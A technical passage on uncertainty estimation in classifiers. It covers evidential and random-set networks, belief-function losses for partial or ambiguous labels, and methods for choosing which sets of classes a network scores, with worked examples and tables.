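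where p_i(x) is the true probability of class i and ν = 1/λ. The total evidence in the target is ν for every input, whatever the size of the training set. With ten classes and ν = 40, the corresponding ignorance mass is always 10/(40 + 10) = 0.2.

This formula does not hold exactly for the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses a different likelihood. Shen and colleagues include a version of that loss in their general result, but their version penalises all the evidence, including the evidence for the true class, which the original removes before applying the penalty.

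Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the distributions that evidential methods predict with a reference distribution, which describes how much a fitted prediction would vary from one training sample to another. They concluded from theory and experiments that these methods do not reproduce the reference distribution and that their uncertainty scores are meaningful only in relative terms.

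The difficulty remains in recent work. Sulc acknowledged in 2026 that the loss for the three-headed network is proper only for a fixed ignorance mass, and cited the 2022 result as a known obstruction. The main term of that loss, −ln m({c}) for the true class c, is lowest in expectation when the mass on each class equals its probability, which leaves none for Θ. Sulc argues that the penalty on m(Θ) sets only the overall level of ignorance mass, and that disagreement between heads determines which inputs get more of it. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 lowered the AUROC for unfamiliar images only from 0.865 to 0.850, which fits that account.

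Yager's rule can produce ignorance mass even when the heads agree. If two heads each put 0.5 on cat and 0.5 on dog, neither puts any mass on Θ, but their conflict mass is 0.5, and the rule moves all of it to Θ. In this design, m(Θ) can therefore rise because the odds are known to be even, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

### Which results apply to random sets

The theorems do not apply directly to random-set networks, because a belief function is not a distribution over probability vectors, but the argument about the two forecasters still applies. For any loss L that compares a belief function with a single true label, the expected loss is Σ p(c) L(Bel, c) over all classes c, so for a given belief function it depends only on the class probabilities p(c). A loss could favour putting mass on {cat, dog} when cat and dog are equally likely, but it would do so whether those equal probabilities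 are known or reflect ignorance.

| Result for Dirichlet networks | Random-set networks with single true labels |
|---|---|
| Known even odds and ignorance lead to the same expected loss | Applies to any loss of this type |
| Without a penalty, the best prediction is certain at every sample size | A close parallel holds: the best outputs have no set mass at any sample size |
| A strong pull towards the uniform distribution leaves permanent uncertainty | Does not apply, because the penalties are zero at the optimum |
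| The target contains a fixed amount of evidence | Applies in part: the target ignores sample size, but it contains no ignorance |

Manchingal and colleagues cite the 2022 paper to criticize Dirichlet networks for uncertainty that does not diminish with more data. Their own loss avoids permanent uncertainty, but uncertainty should also start high and fall as examples accumulate. Their loss does not meet this requirement because its optimum puts no mass on sets of several classes, which leaves none to reduce.

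### Replies to the criticism

Ignorance should vanish with unlimited data, so a good classifier ought to reach the additive optimum, and the derivation does not show that the loss is wrong. The loss is harder to defend for a small sample, where some ignorance would be appropriate but a perfect fit still produces none. A defence of the loss therefore has to rely on how real networks fall short of a perfect fit.

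Manchingal and colleagues rely on the network to learn the relationships between sets from the training data, although they add that the model is "unaware that it is learning for sets of outcomes". This explains how the outputs for overlapping sets become related. But in every training example, the target for a set is the sum of the targets for its members, so a network that learned this relationship perfectly would put no mass on sets of more than one class.

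The account is more persuasive if some distinctions are easier to learn than others. Separating cats and dogs from trucks takes fewer examples than separating cats from dogs. For a new photograph, the output for {cat, dog} might reach 0.95 while the outputs for cat and dog are still at 0.4 and 0.3. This would leave a mass of 0.25 on the pair, which is the intended kind of partial ignorance. However, the two single outputs would have to be too low together, and nothing in the loss prevents them from being too high.

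Others may answer that the source of the mass does not matter if the mass ranks inputs usefully. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and choosing which examples to label next require only relative scores. Shen and colleagues found that Dirichlet networks can do well in such tasks even when they estimate uncertainty poorly, and they consider these networks better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The same could be true of random-set networks, whose credal widths are larger on unfamiliar images.

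This is a good reason to use the score to flag inputs for review, with a threshold chosen on test data. It does not justify reading an interval of [0.4, 0.7] as bounds on a probability, or taking a wide interval as evidence that more training data would help. It also means set mass has to be compared with any score that takes less compute and ranks inputs equally well.

Shen and colleagues propose supplying the missing information by training several networks on resampled versions of the data (the bootstrap), then training a single Dirichlet network to imitate the spread of their predictions. The target then depends on how much the data determine the answer. This improved results on the tasks they tested, but training the extra networks takes more computation, which removes part of the advantage that made single-network methods attractive.

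### An experiment to separate the explanations

Manchingal and colleagues varied the penalty weights, the number of sets and the method of choosing them, but not the amount of training data for a fixed set of test images. A direct test could use photographs of cats and dogs blurred so heavily that nobody can tell them apart, half labelled cat and half labelled dog. The number of these in the training set would be varied across training runs from 0 to 100,000, while the number of clear photographs from all classes stayed fixed. The researchers would record the mass the network assigns to {cat, dog} for new blurred photographs, before any negative values are repaired.

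If the mass measures ignorance, it should be high when the network has seen only a few dozen blurred photographs, enough to rule out trucks but not to establish the odds between the remaining classes. It should fall towards zero as the number of photographs grows, even though the label remains just as unpredictable. A mass that stays high after 100,000 examples would reflect even odds rather than ignorance.

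The other explanations lead to different predictions. Errors in separately fitted outputs should give negative masses about as often as positive ones, and should change when the same network is retrained from a different random start. An effect of the penalties should disappear when both penalty weights are zero. If the useful signal is just mass left over for Θ, a network with only single-class sigmoids should detect unfamiliar photographs equally well. Networks trained on fresh samples of the data would provide a benchmark, since their predictions should differ most from one another where the data leave the odds uncertain.

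## Learning from partial, ambiguous and missing labels

Training on labels that each name exactly one class does not reward a network for putting mass on larger sets. Many real labels are less precise at first. An annotator may be unable to tell a husky from a wolf in a blurred photograph, and five doctors may disagree about the same scan. Data sets usually reduce such answers to a single class before training, which discards the uncertainty. Belief functions can keep that uncertainty in the label, and labels that name sets change what a random-set network should learn.

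### Labels as mass functions

An annotator who knows only that an animal is a cat or a dog gives a label with all its mass on {cat, dog}. When annotators disagree, each answer can get an equal share of the mass, so three votes for "cat" and two for "dog" give 0.6 on {cat} and 0.4 on {dog}. If annotators can answer with sets of classes, some of the mass can go to larger sets. If "cat" comes from a source that is reliable 80% of the time, discounting leaves 0.8 on {cat} and moves 0.2 to Θ, the set of all classes. A missing label has all its mass on Θ, and an ordinary label has all its mass on one class. Since mass functions can represent all these labels, *Learning from partially supervised data using mixture models and belief functions* treats supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning as versions of one problem.

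Several annotators' answers can be merged by averaging their mass functions or by Dempster's rule, and the two methods can give very different labels. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) averages the mass functions when the annotators are not independent. In *Statistics and Machine Learning using belief functions*, Denœux (2017) describes an experiment in which five people rated the plausibility of six emotions for photographs of faces. He combined their ratings by Dempster's rule, after some discounting to avoid total conflict. If five people each put 0.5 on {cat} and 0.5 on {cat, dog}, averaging leaves 0.5 on {cat, dog}, but Dempster's rule, which assumes independent sources, leaves only about 0.03.

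### Weighting predictions by plausibility

To train on such labels, Denœux (2013), in *Maximum likelihood estimation from Uncertain Data in the Belief Function Framework*, generalised the likelihood, which measures how well a model's probabilities fit the data. For one example in a classification problem it becomes

L = Σ pl(c) p(c) over all classes c

where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c and pl(c) is its plausibility under the label. The loss is −ln L. Denœux shows that L equals 1 − κ, where κ is the conflict mass between prediction and label, so training makes the two conflict less.

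Suppose a network predicts 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for truck. The label "cat or dog" gives L = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

| Label | Plausibility of cat, dog, truck | L | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat or dog" | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Three votes "cat", two "dog" | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.42 | 0.868 |
| Three votes "cat", two "cat or dog" | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.62 | 0.478 |
| "Cat", 80% reliable | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
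| No label | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula uses only the plausibilities of single classes, and multiplying them all by the same number just adds a constant to the loss. An evenly split vote, with plausibilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, therefore gives a softmax network the same gradient as the label "cat or dog", even though the two labels are different belief functions.

The likelihood also treats split votes differently from ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose many similar photographs each get three votes for "cat" and two for "dog", and 60% of them show cats. Cross-entropy with the vote shares as targets is lowest when the network predicts 0.6 for cat, but the generalised likelihood with the vote shares as plausibilities is highest when the network predicts 1 for cat. This happens because the likelihood treats each vote as evidence separate from the photograph, although the annotators voted by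 looking at it. Vote shares are therefore a doubtful choice of plausibilities.

### One round of the evidential EM algorithm

The *EM algorithm* is a standard method for fitting a model to incomplete data. It alternates between filling in the missing values with their expected values and refitting the model. Denœux extended it to data described by mass functions and called the result *evidential EM*.

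His example estimates the proportion θ of a population that has a disease. Of six patients, three have it and two do not. For the sixth, the physician gives "ill" and "healthy" a plausibility of 0.5 each. The data table in the paper has its two rows swapped, but the results fit the numbers given here. The algorithm starts from a guess of θ = 0.3.

The expectation step multiplies the current probability of each state by its plausibility and rescales. The uncertain patient counts as

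(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.3

of a case. The maximisation step then re-estimates θ as (3 + 0.3)/6 = 0.55. The next round counts the patient as 0.55 of a case and gives 3.55/6 = 0.592, and after five rounds the estimate settles at 0.6. That is 3/5, the answer from the other five patients alone, as it should be when the physician has no idea. If "ill" had plausibility 1 and "healthy" 0.2, the estimate would settle at about 0.65.

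Denœux proved that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. Like ordinary EM, the algorithm can still stop at a local maximum.

For a classifier, the expectation step gives each class the weight

t(c) = pl(c) p(c) / L

With the label "cat or dog" and the predictions above, the weights are 0.625 for cat, 0.375 for dog and 0 for truck, and the maximisation step uses them as targets. A neural network can be trained without a separate EM procedure, because the gradient of −ln L with respect to the raw score of class c is p(c) − t(c), which is also the gradient of cross-entropy with the weights held fixed.

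With no label, t(c) equals p(c) and the gradient is zero. Denœux points out that logistic regression therefore learns nothing from unlabelled examples. The same is true of an ordinary neural classifier. Linear discriminant analysis can use unlabelled examples because it also models how the features are distributed within each class, and these examples show where the clusters lie.

### Set labels in a random-set network

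The generalised likelihood trains a model that outputs ordinary probabilities rather than masses on sets of classes. A random-set network can use set labels more directly, with belief values as its training targets. If the label is the set S, the target belief in a set A is 1 when A contains all of S and 0 otherwise. For the label {cat, dog}, the target is 0 for {cat} and {dog}, and 1 for {cat, dog}.

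Let q(S) be the probability that an input like x gets the label S. Cross-entropy for each output is lowest at the probability that its target is 1, as with single true labels, so the best output for A is

b(A) = P(S ⊆ A | x) = Σ q(S) over all S ⊆ A

This is the definition of belief with q as the mass function. Möbius inversion over the full power set therefore recovers q, which is never negative and sums to 1. If annotators use the label {cat, dog}, the pair gets positive mass at the optimum, so this mass doesn't come from fitting errors.

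Suppose annotators label photographs like x "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 10% of the time and "cat or dog" 50% of the time. The best outputs are 0.4 for {cat}, 0.1 for {dog} and 1 for the pair, which gives the pair a mass of 0.5. The belief–plausibility interval for cat is [0.4, 0.9]. If every label contains the true class, this interval bounds the frequency of cats, because the 40% of photographs labelled "cat" all show cats and the 10% labelled "dog" do not.

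The mass on the pair measures the annotators' ignorance, not the network's. If the labels keep the same mix, it stays at 0.5 even after a million photographs, but more precise labels would reduce it. It also doesn't indicate whether the training set is small, because the expected loss depends only on how often each label occurs.

Disagreement between annotators who must each choose one class also cannot teach a network to assign mass to sets of several classes through this loss. The target for a split vote is the average of the votes' belief values. In that average, the belief in a set is still the sum of the beliefs in its classes, so the optimum again has no mass on larger sets. This holds for any collection of single-class votes, such as CIFAR-10H, however much people disagree. To teach set mass through this loss, annotators need to be able to give answers such as "cat or dog".

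Encoding a missing label by putting all its mass on Θ, the full set of classes, sets the target for every smaller set to 0, so training pushes all those outputs down. If half the photographs in a collection lacked labels at random, training would favour a mass of 0.5 on Θ even for a clear photograph of a cat. It is better to leave unlabelled examples out, which the generalised likelihood does automatically. A developer could instead use this effect deliberately, by adding strange images labelled with all their mass on Θ so that the network learns to put mass there for similar images.

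### Why annotators give vague labels

A softmax network trained on the same mix of labels with the generalised likelihood predicts a single probability for cat, 0.8. The label "cat or dog" has no effect on how the network divides probability between the two animals, so the division depends only on the precise labels, which are 40% cat and 10% dog. Whether 0.8 is right depends on why the other labels were vague, because two different groups of 100 photographs can produce the same labels.

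| | Cats | Dogs | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally vague about both | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 40 cats, 10 dogs |
| Vague mostly about dogs | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 cats, 40 dogs |

The prediction of 0.8 is correct when the annotators are equally vague about both animals. When they are vague mostly about dogs, the true frequency of cats is 0.5, and collecting more of these labels will not reveal the error. The random-set interval of [0.4, 0.9] contains the true frequency in both cases, but it is wide.

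The probability of seeing label S is

P(S | x) = Σ p(c) P(S | c, x) over all classes c in S

If P(S | c, x) is the same for every class in S, it factors out of the sum as a constant, leaving the likelihood used above. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. It means that the label S gives no information about the true class beyond its membership in S. In the second row of the table, a vague label is itself evidence of a dog, and the likelihood does not account for that evidence.

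Annotators probably break this condition quite often. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an annotator who knows cat breeds well and names them exactly, but gives only sets of possible breeds for dogs. This is harmless when the annotator finds all the dog breeds in a set equally confusing, but not when a set mixes familiar breeds with unfamiliar ones. The problem can't be detected from the original labels, but an expert could check for it by relabelling a sample of the vague cases.

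Denœux would object to describing labels by frequencies like these, because for him a mass function represents what somebody knows about one case. But if the annotators' doubts depend on the true class, the bias in the table appears however we interpret the masses. His method also multiplies likelihoods across examples, which assumes that evidence about one label has no bearing on another. This assumption fails too if an annotator was careless for a whole afternoon.

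### Recovering one class or keeping the set

*Partial-label learning* starts from the same set labels but treats their ambiguity as a nuisance, aiming for a classifier that names the one true class. Li and colleagues explain that some methods give every candidate in the set equal weight, while others try to identify the most likely one. A common loss is −ln of the total probability in the set, and this total is the generalised likelihood for a set label.

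A classifier can learn the true class from ambiguous labels when other examples rule out the alternatives. If huskies sometimes get the label {husky, wolf} and sometimes {husky, fox}, only "husky" fits both. But if husky and wolf always appear together in the labels, every division of probability between them gives the same loss, and the outcome depends on where training starts. Gradient descent can also widen an accidental difference between two classes. With predictions of 0.5 for cat and 0.3 for dog, a step of size 1 on the raw scores for the label "cat or dog" raises the score for cat by 0.125 and the score for dog by 0.075. The odds of cat against dog rise from 1.67 to 1.75, although the label doesn't favour either.

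These methods suit tasks where each input shows one recognisable class and the labels are imprecise only because they were collected cheaply. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify its class, predicting a single class hides uncertainty that the user may need to know about.

Li and colleagues extended evidential deep learning to keep a set-valued label as a set, by adding outputs for evidence in favour of sets of more than one class. The sum of the masses on these sets measures what they call *vagueness*. With three classes, 3 units of evidence for class 1 and 24 for {2, 3}, the masses are 0.1 on class 1, 0.8 on {2, 3} and 0.1 on Θ. The multi-class sets must not overlap, so the network cannot have outputs for both {husky, wolf} and {wolf, fox}.

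Their loss averages the partial-label loss over the predicted distribution, and they prove that it has a weakness. When the label is {husky, wolf}, evidence for the pair, for husky alone or for wolf alone raises the total probability of the pair, so a network can reach a loss near zero with large evidence for all three. They therefore add a penalty on evidence for anything except the label itself. Random-set targets don't need this penalty, because {husky} already has a target of 0 when the label is {husky, wolf}.

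### Missing input features

The generalised likelihood also covers uncertain inputs, if the model includes a probability distribution over the features. A missing feature has plausibility 1 for every value, and summing over the values removes it from the calculation. Denœux tested uncertain features on 286 breast cancer records, of which 20% or 30% were labelled. He added random errors to the features, and his method grouped the unlabelled patients better when he gave it the probability that each value was wrong.

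An ordinary neural classifier does not model the distribution of its inputs, so it needs a second model to do this. Missing features can be informative in the same way as vague labels. For example, if a doctor orders a test only for patients who look ill, a missing result is a sign of health.

### Experiments with imprecise labels

Manchingal and colleagues argue for random sets partly because observations often come as sets, especially when data are missing, but in the main experiments on random-set networks they trained on single true labels. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) criticises these networks for treating labels as flat and mutually independent, and proposes adding logical constraints between coarse and fine classes. A coarse label such as "dog" is a set of breeds, so datasets with both coarse and fine labels would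 be a natural place to try the set targets above.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of a deep network with set outputs. They blurred some images in several photograph collections and replaced the exact label of each blurred image with a set of similar classes. The table shows results for one collection, TinyImageNet, with ten such sets. Overlap is the percentage of classes in either the predicted or the correct set that are in both.

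| Method | Overlap, all images | Overlap, predicted sets only | Single-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a threshold | 83.4 | 66.9 | 79.8 |
| Evidential deep learning with a threshold | 75.9 | 63.5 | 80.7 |
| Prototype layer | 33.4 | 31.1 | 68.2 |
| Conformal prediction (RAPS) | 73.1 | 43.6 | 79.8 |
| Partial-label learning (PiCO) | 57.2 | 35.6 | 64.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 84.4 | 93.4 | 82.5 |

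The large gain is in the middle column, which scores each method only on the images for which it predicted a set, so the methods are scored on different images. Over all images, the gain over plain softmax is one point. The prototype layer is more than eleven points less accurate than softmax, although the two were nearly equal in its designers' experiments. This suggests that some of the rival methods did not train well here.

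On another collection, removing the penalty on unmatched evidence cut the overlap for predicted sets from 94.8 to 62.9 but barely changed accuracy. This is consistent with the proof that the likelihood alone does not distinguish evidence for a set from evidence for its members.

The artificial labels make the task easier than real annotation. Blur marks the images that have set labels, and the label does not depend on which class in the set is true, so coarsening at random holds by design. The experiment shows that a network can learn to reproduce set labels, but it does not show how well a network would learn from annotators who decide for themselves when to be vague.

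Earlier tests mostly used small models. Denœux gave simulated objects wrong labels with varying probability, then compared using each label's error probability, trusting all the labels, and ignoring them. Using the error probabilities gave better groupings than trusting all the labels. In tests on continuous features, it was never worse than ignoring the labels, even when nearly all of them were random. However, the algorithm received the exact error probabilities, which real annotators rarely know. In *Evidential-EM Algorithm Applied to Progressively Censored Observations* (2015), accounting for label uncertainty again worked better than trusting noisy labels, but when errors were frequent, one of the three parameters was estimated no better than without labels. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) found that probability labels gave more accurate estimates of class averages than single-class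 labels at every sample size. Those probabilities came from the true distributions, so they contained information that no annotator would have.

Results with real experts are more modest. Denœux used 1,178 brain recordings from sleeping people, which five experts had checked for a particular waveform. He trained two simple classifiers on the vote shares, on the majority verdict, and on the majority verdict with close votes replaced by ignorance. The average error rates were all between 18.6% and 20.4%, so the choice of labels made a difference of less than two percentage points.

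Some networks were designed to learn from imprecise labels. *Experts Fusion and Multilayer Perceptron Based on Belief Learning* (2008) describes a sonar-image classifier with one output for each set of classes. It was trained on experts' mass functions because the experts could not name the class of a patch with certainty. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *Evidential fully convolutional network for semantic segmentation*, classified pixels with a prototype layer and a training procedure that accepts imprecise labels. They were concerned about pixels on the borders of objects, which usually have a precise label even when nobody can tell which object they belong to. They report better accuracy and calibration on three datasets.

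A shortage of suitable data still limits larger tests. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* notes that few data sets record the annotators' uncertainty in their labels.

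## Choosing which sets of classes the network scores

A random-set network needs an output for every set of classes that can have its own belief value, so someone has to choose those sets. With twenty classes, including every possible set requires 2^20 outputs, or about a million. If the preceding layer has 512 units, the output layer needs about 540 million weights, about twenty times as many as all of ResNet50.

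Allowing only small sets still leaves too many to score. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and giving each of these an output connected to ResNet50's 2,048 features would take about 340 billion weights. Most of the outputs would also be wasted, because few photographs are ambiguous between, for example, a teapot and a goldfish. The list of sets therefore has to be short, and designers try to fill it with sets of classes that the network is likely to confuse.

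### Overlap between classes

Manchingal and colleagues choose the budget in six steps, based on how much the classes overlap in the features of an ordinary classifier.

1. Pass the training images through a classifier that has already learned the classes (ResNet50 in their experiments), and record the features from its next-to-last layer.
2. Reduce the features of each image to three numbers with t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which similar items lie close together.
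3. Fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the points of each class, and draw the ellipsoid around its mean that should contain 95% of them.
4. For each pair of classes, divide the volume that the two ellipsoids share by the total volume they cover. Keep the K pairs with the highest ratios.
5. Do the same for triples, then for sets of four and so on, always keeping the best K sets of any size. Stop when a larger size no longer changes the list.
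6. Add every single class.

If E_c is the ellipsoid of class c, the ratio for a set A is

overlap(A) = volume of the intersection of all E_c / volume of the union of all E_c, over all c in A

Each ellipsoid extends √(7.815 λ) from the mean in both directions along an axis with variance λ. The constant 7.815 is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Manchingal and colleagues give the full length of an axis as 2√7.815 × λ, without the square root of λ, which is probably a misprint. Code that used the printed formula would double the length of an axis with a standard deviation of 2 and halve that of an axis with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the overlaps would depend on the scale of the map.

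For example, suppose the ellipsoids for cat, dog, horse and truck each have a volume of 10. Cat and dog share a volume of 6, dog and horse 4, cat and horse 3, and horse and truck 1. All three animals share a volume of 2, and there are no other overlaps.

| Set | Shared volume | Volume covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| {cat, dog} | 6 | 14 | 0.429 |
| {dog, horse} | 4 | 16 | 0.250 |
| {cat, horse} | 3 | 17 | 0.176 |
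| {cat, dog, horse} | 2 | 19 | 0.105 |
| {horse, truck} | 1 | 19 | 0.053 |

With K = 4, the list first holds the four overlapping pairs. The triple {cat, dog, horse} then replaces {horse, truck}. The set of all four classes has no shared volume, so it changes nothing and the search stops. Adding the single classes gives the network eight outputs instead of 16. With K = 2, the search would stop after the triples and keep only {cat, dog} and {dog, horse}.

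### Early stopping and large sets

Early stopping cannot miss a set that belongs on the list, apart from ties. Adding a class to a set can never increase the shared volume or reduce the volume covered, so a set never has a higher overlap than the smaller sets inside it. If no triple has a high enough overlap to make the list, no set of four does either.

The same property could shorten the search. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and K = 3,000, a triple can enter the list only if all three of its pairs are already there. Since 3,000 pairs can form at most about 76,000 such triples, the search doesn't need to check all 166 million possible triples.

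The drawback is a strong bias towards small sets. A set of five classes contains ten pairs, ten triples and five sets of four, all of which rank at least as high as the full set, so the full set can be chosen only if K is at least 26. With K = 20, which Manchingal and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, no chosen set can have more than four classes. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, and a blurred photograph may clearly show an animal but not which one. Including the set of all six animals would require K to be at least 57.

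Manchingal and colleagues' example predictions for handwritten digits do not fit this account. They include seven triples, such as {0, 1, 7} and {5, 7, 9}. These triples, the pairs inside them and the other pairs in the examples total 31 sets, although K was 20. The code may rank sets differently from the published description, or the examples may come from networks with different values of K.

### Running time and the size of the budget

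The table shows the budgets that Manchingal and colleagues used and the time needed to select them. UMAP is a faster alternative to t-SNE.

| Data | Classes | K | Total outputs | Minutes with t-SNE | Minutes with UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 23 |

The t-SNE step used 50 processor cores and the overlap calculation used 150. Selection happens only once for each data set, and for large collections the paper suggests using a representative sample of the images. The times exclude training the classifier that supplies the features, which took 85 minutes for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. A developer converting an existing classifier has already done this training.

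K is two or three times the number of classes in each case, but no formula determines it. Manchingal and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting K depend on the amount of overlap. A simple version would keep every set whose overlap exceeds a threshold, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

Ranking all sets together may also leave some classes in no set except their own. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a hundred breeds form 4,950 pairs, more than the whole budget. If the breeds overlap heavily, their pairs could displace pairs of other easily confused classes. A quota for each class would prevent this.

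### Confusions that the first classifier does not show

The ellipsoids depend on where one trained classifier places its training images in the feature space. Training pushes the classes apart using any feature that distinguishes them, relevant or not. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow and no husky does, the classifier can separate the two by the snow. Their ellipsoids may then hardly overlap, and {husky, wolf} may be left out of the budget.

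The random-set network could later fail to distinguish between two classes for a photograph of a husky in snow, and it would have no output for the pair. It could split the mass between the two single classes, which would look like known odds, or leave it on Θ, the set of all classes, which would widen the interval for every class equally. Any method that selects sets from training data has this weakness. It matters most for unusual inputs, where a measure of ignorance would be most useful.

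t-SNE adds distortions of its own. It tries to keep close neighbours together, but it does not reliably preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them, and the overlap calculation depends on both. The map also changes with the random starting point and the settings. Fitting one Gaussian to each class is a further simplification. If trucks seen from the front and trucks seen from the side form two separate islands on the map, their common ellipsoid also covers the gap, and it will overlap any class that lies between them.

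Some of the selected sets look odd, such as {cat, truck} and {ship, bird} in the example predictions for CIFAR-10, because people would rarely confuse these classes. For an unclear photograph of a cat, the network predicted "deer" with a pignistic probability of 0.333. The largest mass on any set of several classes was 0.176, on {cat, truck}. Distortion by t-SNE could explain why this pair is in the budget, although the classifier's features may really be similar for some cats and trucks. Either way, a user would find the result hard to interpret.

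Without the map, a Gaussian over all 2,048 features would have about two million variances and covariances to estimate, and the CIFAR-10 training set in these experiments had only about 4,000 images per class. Manchingal and colleagues suggest reducing the dimensions with principal component analysis or an autoencoder instead. Principal component analysis would preserve large distances better than the map does, but classes that are separate in the full space could still overlap after the reduction.

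The budget may also go out of date if new data keep arriving. Manchingal and colleagues propose updating the Gaussians as data come in and recomputing the overlaps only when the clusters have moved far enough. Reselecting the sets would take little computation, but each set added to the budget needs a new output, which has to be trained.

### Counting confusions directly

A more direct method is to count a classifier's mistakes. A *confusion matrix* records how often the classifier assigns images of each true class to each possible class. Tong and colleagues used one in 2021 to find similar classes for their prototype network. They rescaled each column of the matrix to sum to 1 and measured the distances between columns. They then applied *hierarchical clustering*, which starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The resulting sets limited the answers the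 classifier could give, such as "class 1 or class 2", but not the sets that could have mass.

They built their matrix from the training images, where a deep network may make very few mistakes to count. Held-out images would be more informative because they show which classes the network confuses on new inputs.

Woodley and colleagues counted a network's mistakes early in training, when it makes more of them. They trained a graph network on two collections of driving scenes, ROAD and nuScenes, and recorded which classes it confused during a warm-up of one pass through the data for ROAD and three for nuScenes. They then added up to 64 pairs and triples of classes to the single classes, which gave 74 outputs for ROAD and 72 for nuScenes. They do not specify how they turned the confusion counts into a score for a pair or triple.

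The method needs neither t-SNE nor a fully trained classifier. However, the classes that the network confuses after one pass may just be slow to learn, and it may separate them easily by the end of training. Classes that remain hard to tell apart would be better candidates.

The experiments also tested whether the network could detect classes it had not trained on, which made some of the added sets useless. For nuScenes, Woodley and colleagues kept two of the eight classes out of training. The other six form only 15 pairs and 20 triples, so at least 29 of the 64 added sets must contain a class with no training examples. How often the network mistakes examples of that class for others could not have been measured during the warm-up.

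The network also learns nothing new from outputs for sets that include held-out classes. If {car, bus} is in the budget and no training example is a bus, the target for {car, bus} is always the same as the target for {car}. A set that contains only held-out classes always has a target of 0. For ROAD, the eight known classes form 84 pairs and triples, so a budget of 64 sets could be filled from these alone, which would avoid the problem.

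### Clusters of images and of words

Clustering can also produce a budget without comparing classes one by one. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* groups all the training images by their features and takes the set of labels found in each group. A group of maple and oak photographs, for example, adds {maple, oak} to the budget. The method drops very large sets, because assigning mass to them comes close to expressing total ignorance, and always keeps the single classes. It then replaces each class with its broader category to get a second budget for coarse labels, so {maple, oak} becomes {tree}.

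This avoids the need for a single ellipsoid per class. Trucks seen from the front and from the side can belong to different groups and contribute to different sets. But if a set includes every label in its group, a single mislabelled photograph can add an unrelated class. Requiring a minimum number of images per label would easily fix this.

Language models need a much larger budget. They generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and choosing the next token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so a complete output layer would need 2^32,000 outputs, including about 512 million for pairs alone. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (April 2025) describes a method that applies hierarchical clustering to the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a pre-trained model. The clustering divides the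 tokens into K groups, and each group becomes a set in the budget.

With K = 8,000, the output layer grows from 32,000 to 40,000 units for Llama 2 and from 51,200 to 59,200 for the smaller Phi-2. The sets include [cattle, sheep], [shame, pity] and [maintain, retain, maintained, retained]. Most are small, with 2,142 pairs, 1,940 triples and 1,562 sets of four. The largest has 162 members, mainly punctuation marks and other symbols.

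Each token belongs to only one group, so the budget can contain {quiet, calm, quietly} but not also {calm, peaceful}. Overlapping sets matter because the right alternatives depend on the sentence. A model may be uncertain between the dates 1967 and 1968 in one sentence and between two people whose names have nothing else in common in another.

Mass on a set of similar tokens also does not necessarily indicate ignorance. In "the sea was very ...", both "quiet" and "calm" are good continuations, and further training would not make either one wrong. Mass on the pair would then reflect ordinary variety in language, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The clustering method finds words that can replace one another, but a model's ignorance is often about facts.

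### Experiments on the number of sets

Manchingal and colleagues compared their 20 selected sets with the full power set on CIFAR-10, using ResNet50 for both networks. They also tried 20 sets selected with UMAP. The AUROC values, in percent, are for detecting unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers and of landscapes and buildings.

| | 20 sets, t-SNE | 20 sets, UMAP | Full power set |
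|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.53 | 92.97 | 92.66 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 94.91 | 94.31 | 93.39 |
| AUROC, scenes | 97.39 | 96.22 | 95.84 |
| Credal width, familiar images | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Credal width, house numbers | 0.260 | 0.341 | 0.408 |
| Credal width, scenes | 0.587 | 0.582 | 0.669 |

The network had higher accuracy and AUROC with the shorter list. Manchingal and colleagues explain that the full power set is more expressive in theory, but that so many outputs make it harder for the network to learn and more likely to overfit.

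The penalties for invalid masses may also have disadvantaged the full power set. Manchingal and colleagues tuned the penalty weights with K = 20, and the same weights have a stronger effect when there are more sets. With 1,024 outputs, the penalty gradient from one negative mass can be about as large as the cross-entropy gradient for an output. The belief in each single class is also used to calculate 512 masses, so many penalties can act on it at once. Retuning the weights for the full power set might narrow the gap of 0.87 percentage points.

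The full power set gave wider credal sets for every type of image. Designers want this on unfamiliar images, but it is a drawback on familiar images if the network classifies most of them correctly. The widths for house numbers also varied much less with the full power set, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.322 for the 20 selected sets. The difference in mean width between familiar images and house numbers is about three times the typical standard deviation for the full power set, but only about equal to it for the 20 selected sets.

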